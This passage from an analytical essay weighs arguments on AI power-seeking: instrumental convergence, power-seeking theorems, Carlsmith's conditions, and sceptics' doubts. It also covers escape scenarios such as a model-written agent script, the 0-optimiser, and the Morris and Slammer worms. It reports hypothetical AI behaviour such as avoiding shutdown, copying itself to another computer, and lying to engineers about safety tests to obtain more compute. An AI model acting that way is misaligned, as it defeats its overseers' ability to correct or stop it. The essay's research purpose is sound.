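The main objection is that nobody knows how to keep a program from gaining that knowledge. A commenter under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* agreed that a truly self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Training for accurate prediction could therefore produce the self-knowledge that the design is meant to exclude, and the commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. Byrnes withdrew one of his examples, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, after realising that the predictive model it settled on might well represent itself.

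A further difficulty would arise if the oracle became famous. Once newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has cured cancer, the oracle's model of the world will include that machine. If someone then asks how Alzheimer's disease might be cured, the most likely scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico ask their oracle. The answer would then depend on what the oracle predicts an oracle would say. Byrnes suggested asking for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle. This seems a reasonable fix, but it relies on somebody having thought of it.

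Another commenter disputed the sharp distinction between the calculation and the world, arguing that evolution has spread over the planet without any concept of itself, and that a program whose only goal was to have zeros in its memory might exploit one security hole after another by accident. Such scenarios usually require each lucky step to bring an immediate benefit, and the 100-bit calculation lacks this partial feedback.

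Developers have not kept to the design. Byrnes considered it incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, because a system trained this way represents its own actions. AI companies now train language models by reinforcement learning and connect them to tools, so those models have many opportunities to learn that their outputs affect the world.

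### Why many goals favour power

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why a program that could gain power would have a reason to try. It is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reasons to gain power and resources. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known formulation in 2012. A program built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither could do its job if somebody switched it off. On this argument, both would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even if neither was greedy or afraid of death.

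Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this treats several claims as one. Power may well help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, because they usually have more than one goal. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people who do pursue money have no interest in ruling the world. Anyone arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that agents would pursue power that far, which is much harder than showing that power is useful.

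### Counting end states

Alexander Turner and co-authors tried to formalise the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

A small example shows the idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, and the right branch leads to a junction with a choice of three. The agent stays for ever in whichever end state it picks, so in the long run only that state's reward matters. Now draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so:

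chance that the right branch is best = 3/4

If the right branch led to 99 end states, the chance would be 99%. We can work this out without knowing anything about the agent's goal, so the result seems to apply to agents in general.

Turner and his co-authors also defined the power of a state. In the simplified form that Thorstad gives:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value from the state − the state's own reward)

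The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The average is over the rewards the agent might have. The first factor stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every reward in the example is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The single end state has a power of 50, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 75, the average of the highest of three draws.

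The theorems take any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random, and consider the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Four different rewards can go on the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the right. More generally, if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

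The theorem about optimal actions applies only if the agent cannot reach the states on either branch by taking some other action at the fork. The condition fails if the agent can also step back and return to the fork later, because stepping back leaves both branches open. The theorem therefore suits irreversible changes, such as death and permanent shutdown, better than everyday choices that an agent can reverse.

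In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model that focuses on resources. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the state of each one. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would be worth more to it elsewhere. This is similar to the recommendation system that sacrificed community well-being because its target left that out.

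### Why the agent needn't be optimal

No real agent is optimal, so theorems about optimal policies might have little relevance to real machines. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker requirement, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

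They illustrate this with Pac-Man, the video game character. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so he chooses death. If we swap the numbers for death and the cherry, he chooses the cherry, and if we swap those for death and the apple, he chooses the apple. Every setting of the utilities that leads to death therefore has two variants that lead to survival, and these variants are all different. In general, if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n such variants, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

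The proof depends only on how the rule's choice changes when the settings change, so the rule doesn't have to maximise anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random also qualifies, since it ends with fruit two times out of three. A rule that always picks the ghost doesn't qualify, because no setting changes its choice.

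This looks awkward for premise 2. If a random rule tends to seek power, why should a program need intelligence to acquire it?

But these rules choose among outcomes, whereas a program on a computer chooses among outputs. A random choice between a ghost, a cherry and an apple usually picks a fruit, because two of the three options are fruits. A random choice among 2¹⁰⁰ output sequences will almost certainly fail to open the second computer, because only one sequence opens it. To choose an outcome, a program has to know which output leads to it, and that takes a world model or a great many tries. The theorems describe which outcomes a program would choose if it could reach them, so they assume an ability that, according to premise 2, unintelligent programs lack.

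Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods become more powerful, they will become more retargetable, meaning that developers can direct them to more kinds of behaviour. The flexibility that makes an AI useful for many tasks would then also give it a tendency to seek power.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad had already raised five objections to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and he developed some of them further in 2026. One is that the theorems prove less than people conclude from them. An agent that keeps its options open or avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower humanity. In the mathematical sense, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if its only goals are to save whales and drink green tea. Turner and his co-authors also suggest that optimal agents will accumulate resources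 at other agents' expense, but they call this a conjecture.

Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume little about what an agent wants, we can predict very few of its tendencies. The agent would tend to preserve its options and its current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

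Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that a catastrophe would follow. But at this stage, the argument about intelligence and power requires only that intelligent programs sometimes acquire power. A program that copies itself to another computer to avoid shutdown has done that, even if it has no plans against humanity.

His Dreamland example is a stronger objection to the counting argument, because it shows that the result depends on how someone chooses to divide up the states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states where the agent can move around for ever, counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, the alternative has three, and all the rewards are independent, the chance that the best state is in Dreamland is 1,000 in 1,003. Either designers have found a remarkably easy way to keep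 agents out of trouble, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that the 1,000 states are much alike and value them about equally. In the second case Dreamland counts as a single state, and the odds are again 3 to 1 in favour of the alternative.

This objection doesn't defeat the informal argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on counting states. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in Dreamland, however many rooms there are. To make paperclips, the agent needs steel and electricity, and so do agents with many other goals about the outside world.

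A further objection is that an agent gets its values from its upbringing or training, not by random shuffling. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values is equally valid mathematically, but he could not easily have grown up with them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, designers choose the training data that a capable agent learns from, so most of the arrangements a theorem counts may never be realistic possibilities.

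This seems correct, so the theorems can't give the probability that a particular AI will seek power, or show that training will succeed. Designers who aim at good values may accidentally instill values that favour power, and whether they do depends on the training methods. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have argued that power-seeking can be likely in trained agents too, although Thorstad thinks their result concerns shutdown and keeping options open more than power over people.

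Thorstad doubts that the misses will be large enough. He accepts that simple systems often find silly ways to score well. One system, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he thinks language models understand too much to make such mistakes on a large scale. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

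A refusal in a conversation is fairly weak evidence, because it shows that a model can produce the right answer but not what it would do with a real laboratory and a deadline. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation in his 2024 paper. He complains that arguments for AI risk treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. But an agent can understand an objection without giving it any weight, as human criminals often do.

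*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes something of a middle position. It argues that the thesis has limited predictive value because, without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one can't always tell which option brings more power. For instance, whether money or computers would help a program more depends on what it wants to do. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because an agent that controls everything doesn't have to choose between money and computers. If so, agents that could gain only a little power would be a poor guide to agents that could gain a great deal.

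### Carlsmith's conditions

Instrumental convergence is only one part of the case for catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six conditions, which Thorstad reproduces. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build sufficiently powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building agents with the right goals is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
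4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each condition depend on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If someone gave every condition an 80% chance, the chance of all six would be about 26%. (Those figures are only an illustration.)

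Capability matters most to the first and fifth conditions. The second is about what people want to build, and the third and fourth are largely about targets. So someone could agree that a program needs intelligence to acquire power and still expect most intelligent programs never to acquire much of it. Critics have attacked nearly every condition. Some philosophers reject the sixth because they deny that a future without people would be a catastrophe.

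### When a program with no wants writes an agent

Carlsmith's first condition requires the systems to be both powerful and agents. The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, separates these two properties with a story about a language model that isn't an agent. The model has excellent intuition but no wants, no memory between uses and no conception of itself as a particular machine. It can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds, and it produces text only when somebody asks.

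A model's owner needs paperclips and asks it for the best way to get a lot of them by tomorrow. The model lists two online shops. The owner asks for a better way, and the model outputs a script of a few lines that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

The script is a crude agent, since it has a goal, generates options and acts on them. The model wrote it because a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to a question about getting paperclips, not because it wished to become an agent. In Veedrac's version, the owner reads the script and doesn't run it. If he ran it, it might crash or place a dozen duplicate orders. In the worst case, some of the generated programs would add error handling, record one another's results and take over other computers, until they became a much more capable agent than anyone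 asked for.

Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous options available. Agents are the most effective tool for many of those tasks. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, since it might then suggest calling a different model.

The first part of this is convincing. A system that gives good answers to broad questions will sometimes propose an agent, even if it wants nothing. The escalation is far less certain. As printed, the script wouldn't start properly, because it calls the model by an invented file name, as Veedrac acknowledges. It also misspells a variable, so each request for code would leave out the idea the code was supposed to implement. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a thousand programs writing further programs would give it many more chances to make them.

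A critical comment under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* calls the essay more of a story than an argument. The commenter reads it as claiming that agency is independent of optimisation power, which they consider "clearly false for any reasonable definitions" of the two. They argue that people have to think *while* they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine a system working out every step before agency comes in. Veedrac replied that the model in the story also works one step at a time. On this account, optimisation power is the ability to propose a good next action, given what has happened so far, and agency is carrying that action out.

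The commenter's argument is stronger for long and difficult projects. If a plan to gain control of a network goes wrong at the third step, something has to notice and change the fourth. But Veedrac is right that the part that carries out the steps and reports back can be very simple, even a loop of a few lines, if the model inside the loop is good enough. Agency then contributes to acquired power without containing much intelligence of its own, and a harmless-looking script can become dangerous when somebody connects it to a better model.

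The model also doesn't have to persuade anyone to run its code. Another commenter pointed to a tool that let people operate a computer's command line in plain English through GPT-3, an early language model. The tool's users had already decided to let a model's output run on their machines.

Most of the remaining discussion concerned how broad a problem must be before a very good solution becomes dangerous. One commenter observed that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that it was harmless, because a number leaves little room for anything else. A request for the shortest program to carry out the measurement is riskier, since programs can do almost anything. By contrast, Veedrac thought that having goals and acting on them did not make a dog very dangerous. *Agents are dangerous* similarly argues that only an agent's world model limits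 the domain in which it can optimise.

Making the wing program's search a million times faster, for example, would only produce better wings. Suppose instead that it searched through possible messages to the engineers, and used an accurate model of the engineers to predict which message would lead them to build the fastest aircraft. It would still have no wants, and its code might be hardly any longer. But some of the best messages might be lies about the safety tests, and others might be requests for a bigger computer.

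## The case that intelligence brings less power than the argument assumes

The program that writes to the aircraft engineers gets its bigger computer only if the engineers have one and choose to hand it over. Writing a better message improves its odds, but the program still can't create a budget or overrule the manager who has to approve the machine. Sceptics about the link between intelligence and power think most power is like this, in that other people hold it and being clever is only one way of getting them to share it.

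### Clever people don't run the world

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, set out many of these doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She agrees that intelligence helps people gain power, but points out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty do too. She knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually beat an advantage in the others.

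Her evidence is mostly about people. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but far from world domination. Elected representatives are somewhat cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but have no obvious control over them.

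Grace doubts the objection that people are all nearly equal in ability, so that comparing them reveals little about a machine far above the human range. In chess, the best and worst human players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, and rough guesses put an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. On these figures, the human range makes up a sizeable part of the distance from random play to the best human play.

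The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, draws the opposite conclusion from human differences. Human abilities span a narrow range in absolute terms (people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards), but Branwen thinks these small differences strongly influence who becomes a scientist, a politician or a criminal. Both views could be right, since intelligence might get someone into parliament without determining who runs the country. But neither view draws on a case of a mind far above the human range competing with people, so IQ and income are weak evidence about superhuman machines in either direction.

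### What one mind adds to a society

People do control elephants, but Grace thinks this has less to do with individual intelligence than with sharing and accumulating discoveries. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or smelted metal, so brains alone can't explain those later advances.

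If that's right, we shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat more intelligent than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it to build an empire, but they didn't run the empire.

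The weakness of this argument is that software doesn't have to be one mind. A commenter under Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals, each with a physicist's grasp of technology and a politician's grasp of people. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, but she still sees two obstacles. Some knowledge is built into factories and habits rather than written down. A person's power also depends on being employed, paid, listened to and protected by law. An AI's wages would presumably go to its owner, so it could do brilliant work for years and still own nothing.

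### Small forces and large empires

People who worry about AI takeover often point to the European conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque's small Portuguese fleets took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean trade.

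These cases don't test raw intelligence, since there is no reason to think the Europeans were cleverer than the people they conquered. Steel and horses gave them an enormous advantage in Peru, as did ships with cannon in the Indian Ocean, but whole societies had developed these over centuries, which is Grace's point about Bob. The Europeans also benefited from disease, which nobody had planned. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. An epidemic had probably also killed Atahualpa's father, and the war over the succession had only just ended when Pizarro arrived.

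Cortés also relied on allies. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs made up most of the army that besieged the capital. The year before, the Aztecs had driven him out and killed hundreds of his men, and he survived because the Tlaxcalans took him in.

Planning is the factor closest to intelligence, and it did matter. Cortés exploited old hatreds and seized the ruler, and Pizarro could copy his example. But similar men with similar weapons also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. The conquests show that a small group can gain enormous power quickly, so a weak starting position doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that good planning is enough. A machine would also find divided societies and willing allies, but it would have something like steel or smallpox only if it could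 obtain or build it.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. They blame the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence for clouding people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

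They also reject the usual comparison between a machine and an unaided person. Human ability includes the tools people use, so the fair comparison is with trained people who have AI tools. They doubt that the wide lead machines have in chess would extend to most tasks against such people. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if the prediction about persuasion holds, it covers only some routes to power, because a program that needed human helpers could pay them.

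In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society, and that harm comes when people deploy a system, so people have many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious, and a more intelligent program wouldn't by itself reform the institutions responsible.

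Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, was surprised that the essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better designs don't remove the external bottlenecks. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) agrees with them that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

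Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power are *and should be* external, so their claim is partly a recommendation. A rule that two people must approve every payment, for example, limits a program only while the company keeps the rule and the program can't get round it. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but we can't use it to predict how long the limits will last.

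### When problems get harder faster than ability grows

The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Branwen quotes at length, based another objection on chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard, because the work grows much faster than the molecule does. A trillion times more computing can handle a problem a million times larger if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but only about 40 more parts if the work doubles with every added part.

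Naam thinks that designing minds is probably like this. In one simple version, the human team has an ability of 1, and in a given time it can build a machine with an ability of 2. The work needed to build a mind grows with the square of that mind's ability, and each machine spends the same time building the next one. Then:

next ability = 2 × √(current ability)

The series runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and levels off at 4. There is no explosion, but the last machine is four times as able as the entire team that started the process. This is Branwen's first reply, that growth can leave people far behind without continuing forever. The model also holds the amount of computing constant, and a machine might obtain more.

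His second reply is that complexity theory describes how hard a problem is, not how much better one solver is than another. A maze is equally complex for everyone, but one solver may still be a hundred times faster than another. The theory's most discouraging results also concern exact answers in the worst case, and a good approximation is often enough. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is a very hard problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

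Solvers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that steers badly does fine once somebody paints lines on the floor. (A sceptic could answer that painting the floor requires permission to paint it, so this trick depends on already having some power.)

Branwen is right that complexity theory sets no useful ceiling on AI, but some steps still take time however intelligent the machine is. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years. It might also design better trials and need fewer of them, just as the person who listened to the lock needed 20 tests instead of a million. But a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years has to run for five years. Gaining money and trust can take time too, because a lender or regulator may want to see a track record first.

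Time also matters in self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that AI capabilities can't grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero, which won't happen if every round requires a new chip factory. This is only partly reassuring, because growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by a fixed date.

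### Small edges, repeated

Branwen points out that a small advantage can be enough to win, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. The chess program Komodo's 2016 rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating implied that Komodo would score about 94% against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Much smaller edges also add up. Suppose a program has a 55% chance of winning each contest, and the contests are independent. Its chance of winning exactly k out of n is:

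C(n, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k contests it wins. Adding this up for every k above half of n gives its chance of winning most of them:

| Contests | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A trading firm might have something like this edge, with thousands of small bets and no single loss that ruins it. Many struggles for power are different. If one shared cause decides every contest, such as whether the government backs the program's owner, the chance of winning most of them stays at 55%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two results lowers the chance of winning most of 101 contests from 84% to roughly 62%.

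Some contests also can't be repeated after a loss. If people shut a program down the first time they catch it breaking into a computer, a 99% success rate gives it only a 36% chance of getting through 101 break-ins. But if the program can fail without consequence and needs only one success, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 64% chance over 101 attempts. So the value of an edge, even a large one, depends on which side can lose and keep going.

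Compounding also takes longer when the other side starts richer. Grace asks why Charlotte, who is more intelligent, should end up with more control than David, who has more of everything else. Suppose David starts with 100 times Charlotte's resources, and hers grow by 5% a year while his grow by 3%. She catches up after about 240 years. If her resources could double every year, perhaps because she is software that can be copied, she would catch up in about seven. Sceptics and their critics disagree mostly about which growth rate is realistic, which can't be determined from IQ scores.

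### The argument applied to companies

Grace's broadest objection is that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations. A large company pursues goals, nobody knows how to give it exactly human values, and it can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, companies should have taken control of the future from everyone else. Instead, they cause real problems that people mostly keep within bounds. Companies may differ from AI because they are made of people, who can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace responds that the argument about AI must then include these differences and show that they matter.

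That is a fair demand, and AI could well meet it. A company's staff can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper, and copies of a program might do neither. A company can also come to rule territory, as the English East India Company did. It began as a trading business, acquired an army, and from 1765 collected the taxes of Bengal. It needed bankers, soldiers and Indian allies to do so, and the British state took over its territories in 1858, but its rule had done harm by then.

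The sceptics accept that intelligence helps a system gain power, but they deny that it is enough regardless of the system's resources, legal position, allies and time. None of their arguments implies that a system with great power would be safe. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, although she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her objections, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, are to the step from intelligent programs to powerful ones, not to premise 1.

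## Whether unintelligent processes can gain power for themselves

Premise 2 seems true of programs like the wing program, which cannot look for a second computer. But Byrnes's critics doubted that it holds for every program without foresight. In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes challenged one critic to describe a global catastrophe caused by a program that optimises something without using a world model to plan. The critic replied with the 0-optimiser, the program mentioned earlier whose goal is to have only zeros in its memory.

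### The 0-optimiser

The 0-optimiser can read and write memory, and it represents nothing else. Once it has set every bit within its reach to zero, it keeps trying things until it finds, by chance, a gap in the operating system's security that lets it write zeros in other programs' memory. With some luck it doesn't destroy itself, and it starts using the network by accident. Some of its messages bring back replies full of zeros, so it sends more of them, and the traffic overwhelms other computers. A few steps later it has knocked out the internet, then all radio communication, and finally it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

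The commenter admits that this takes a lot of luck, but thinks we shouldn't underestimate how "lucky" a powerful optimiser can be. Evolution is a similarly simple process, and it has produced very complex results.

The first escape could plausibly happen by luck. Software testers already find security holes by fuzzing, which means feeding programs random input until something breaks. The escape also brings an immediate gain, because more memory means more zeros. The same commenter recalled a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its competitors on the same machine had none left, although it had no information about them.

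The later steps are much harder to believe. The program's own instructions are in memory, so if it writes zeros wherever it can, it will probably erase itself or crash the operating system. Once memory contains only zeros, receiving more over the network doesn't raise the score, unless the score also counts zeros received. The last step earns no reward at all, because a transmitter that emits deadly radiation puts no more zeros in memory than one that plays music, so nothing favours the deadly one. Somebody would probably also have unplugged the computer by then.

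A strategy that a system finds by chance also has to survive further training. Byrnes's follow-up post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, considers whether a system that learns by prediction, as the oracle does, would manipulate people into supplying files that are very easy to predict, such as files of only zeros. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts the system after each mistake so that it would have been likelier to get that particular prediction right. If the designers fix the data and its order in advance, seeking easier files never improves a prediction, so a system that stumbled on this strategy would be just as likely to lose it again. Byrnes has since added a note that he is less confident about this argument.

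Selection can also happen outside the program. Another commenter under the oracle post pointed out that people keep some AI projects running and shut others down. If an oracle has a bias that helps its project survive, and newer projects imitate the survivors, the bias will spread even though no oracle represents it. Byrnes replied that engineers also copy the features they like from one camera to the next, and nobody worries about that. The comparison is reassuring only if engineers know what they are copying, as they can when they inspect a camera's lens. They may not know which behaviours of a large neural network made it popular.

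### Short steps and wide gaps

The 100-bit sequence that a program would need 40 trillion years to guess in one go becomes easy if something confirms it in stages. With k equal stages:

most tries needed = k × 2^(100/k)

At a leisurely one try per second, the worst cases are:

| Stages | Bits per stage | Most tries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 40 billion trillion years |
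| 2 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 71 million years |
| 4 | 25 | 134 million | 4 years |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 | under 3 hours |
| 20 | 5 | 640 | 11 minutes |

The searcher is equally stupid in every row. It just gets more information from its surroundings in the lower ones.

Assuming equal stages favours blind search, though. If five stages have 10 bits each and a sixth has 50, the search can take 36 million years, nearly all of it on the sixth. A single gap that wide is enough to stop blind search, however easy the other stages are. An intelligent process can sometimes cross the gap by predicting what is on the other side.

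Fuzzing improved greatly when programmers gave it this kind of feedback. In 2014 the security researcher Michał Zalewski gave his fuzzer a text file containing only the word "hello" and had the fuzzer test a program that reads JPEG images. The fuzzer altered the file at random and kept any version that made the program run a new part of its code. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it had produced a valid image, although nobody had told it what an image file looks like.

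Natural selection works in stages too. A mutation that helps an organism reproduce becomes common and later mutations build on it, but selection does not favour a mutation that would help only in combination with nine others. In *Stupidity of Evolution*, Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor call evolution stupid because it searches slowly and can reach only a very limited part of the space of possible designs. They find it remarkable that an accidental optimiser without a brain works at all.

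In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues filmed bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. They filled a plate more than a metre long with nutrient jelly and added the antibiotic in strips, with the strongest dose in the middle. Bacteria spread in from the edges and stopped at each boundary until a mutant appeared that could live in the next strip. In less than two weeks they were growing in about 3,000 times the dose that would have stopped their ancestors. If the first dose was too strong, the bacteria couldn't cross into it without a weaker strip in between.

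Copying preserves whatever worked and also supplies more searchers for the next round. Under ideal conditions, a gut bacterium can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell becomes a billion in ten hours. If a useful mutation occurs once in ten million divisions, that growth yields about a hundred useful mutations. Bacteria make these extra searchers out of food, whereas the blind searcher with the 20-switch lock had to buy a thousand robots to search faster.

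### How cyanobacteria changed the air

The build-up of oxygen in the air is probably the largest known change made by a process without foresight. It began with cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Geologists date the first lasting rise in oxygen to roughly 2.4 to 2.3 billion years ago, when a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen disappears from the rocks. Cyanobacteria may have evolved hundreds of millions of years earlier, with iron and volcanic gases absorbing most of the oxygen they produced, but researchers still disagree about when they appeared.

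The effect on other life is also uncertain. Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, and it may have caused a mass extinction, as popular accounts often say, but microbes leave too few fossils for anyone to count the species that vanished. Relatives of these microbes still live in mud and in animals' guts. The oxygen may also have destroyed methane that kept the planet warm and so helped to cause a severe ice age, though the dates are disputed. Much later, oxygen allowed large animals to evolve.

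Cyanobacteria are a good counterexample to the idea that only intelligent processes can gain power on a planetary scale. Nobody gave them that power. They spread through the oceans by copying themselves wherever there was light, water and nutrients, and each cell's growth depended on conditions immediately around it.

But the rise of oxygen is a poor model of the 0-optimiser. Selection favoured cells that captured energy, and oxygen was a by-product, like the lost well-being in the recommendation example. The oxygen also took a hundred million years to poison neighbouring organisms, which gave any that could react plenty of time to do so.

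### The Morris worm

Software can spread much faster than bacteria. A worm is a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reconstructs the best-known early case hour by hour.

Somebody ran the worm on a computer at Cornell University at about 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988. It had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley and Princeton within the next two hours. Soon after midnight, Princeton's main computer crashed under the load. Each copy was meant to check whether another was already running on the same machine, and if so, one of the two would eventually quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, which was probably the main reason machines filled up with copies until they could do nothing else.

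GAO (1989), the US Congress's audit office, estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers then on the internet. People lost computing time and working time, but the worm apparently did no permanent damage. GAO added that a few changes to the worm's code could have caused widespread damage and exposed private information. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* later described it as the first major attack on computers across a whole network.

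People stopped the worm in about two days. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies and disassembled them, and within 12 hours the Berkeley group had published temporary measures to halt the spread. They had to send their instructions over the same network that the worm was clogging, and many sites couldn't receive them because they had disconnected for safety. A Harvard programmer had heard about the worm from its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris. At 3:34 a.m. the programmer posted an anonymous warning with three brief ways to stop it, but the warning took well over 24 hours to get through.

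### Slammer

The Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues analysed its traffic that year and found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

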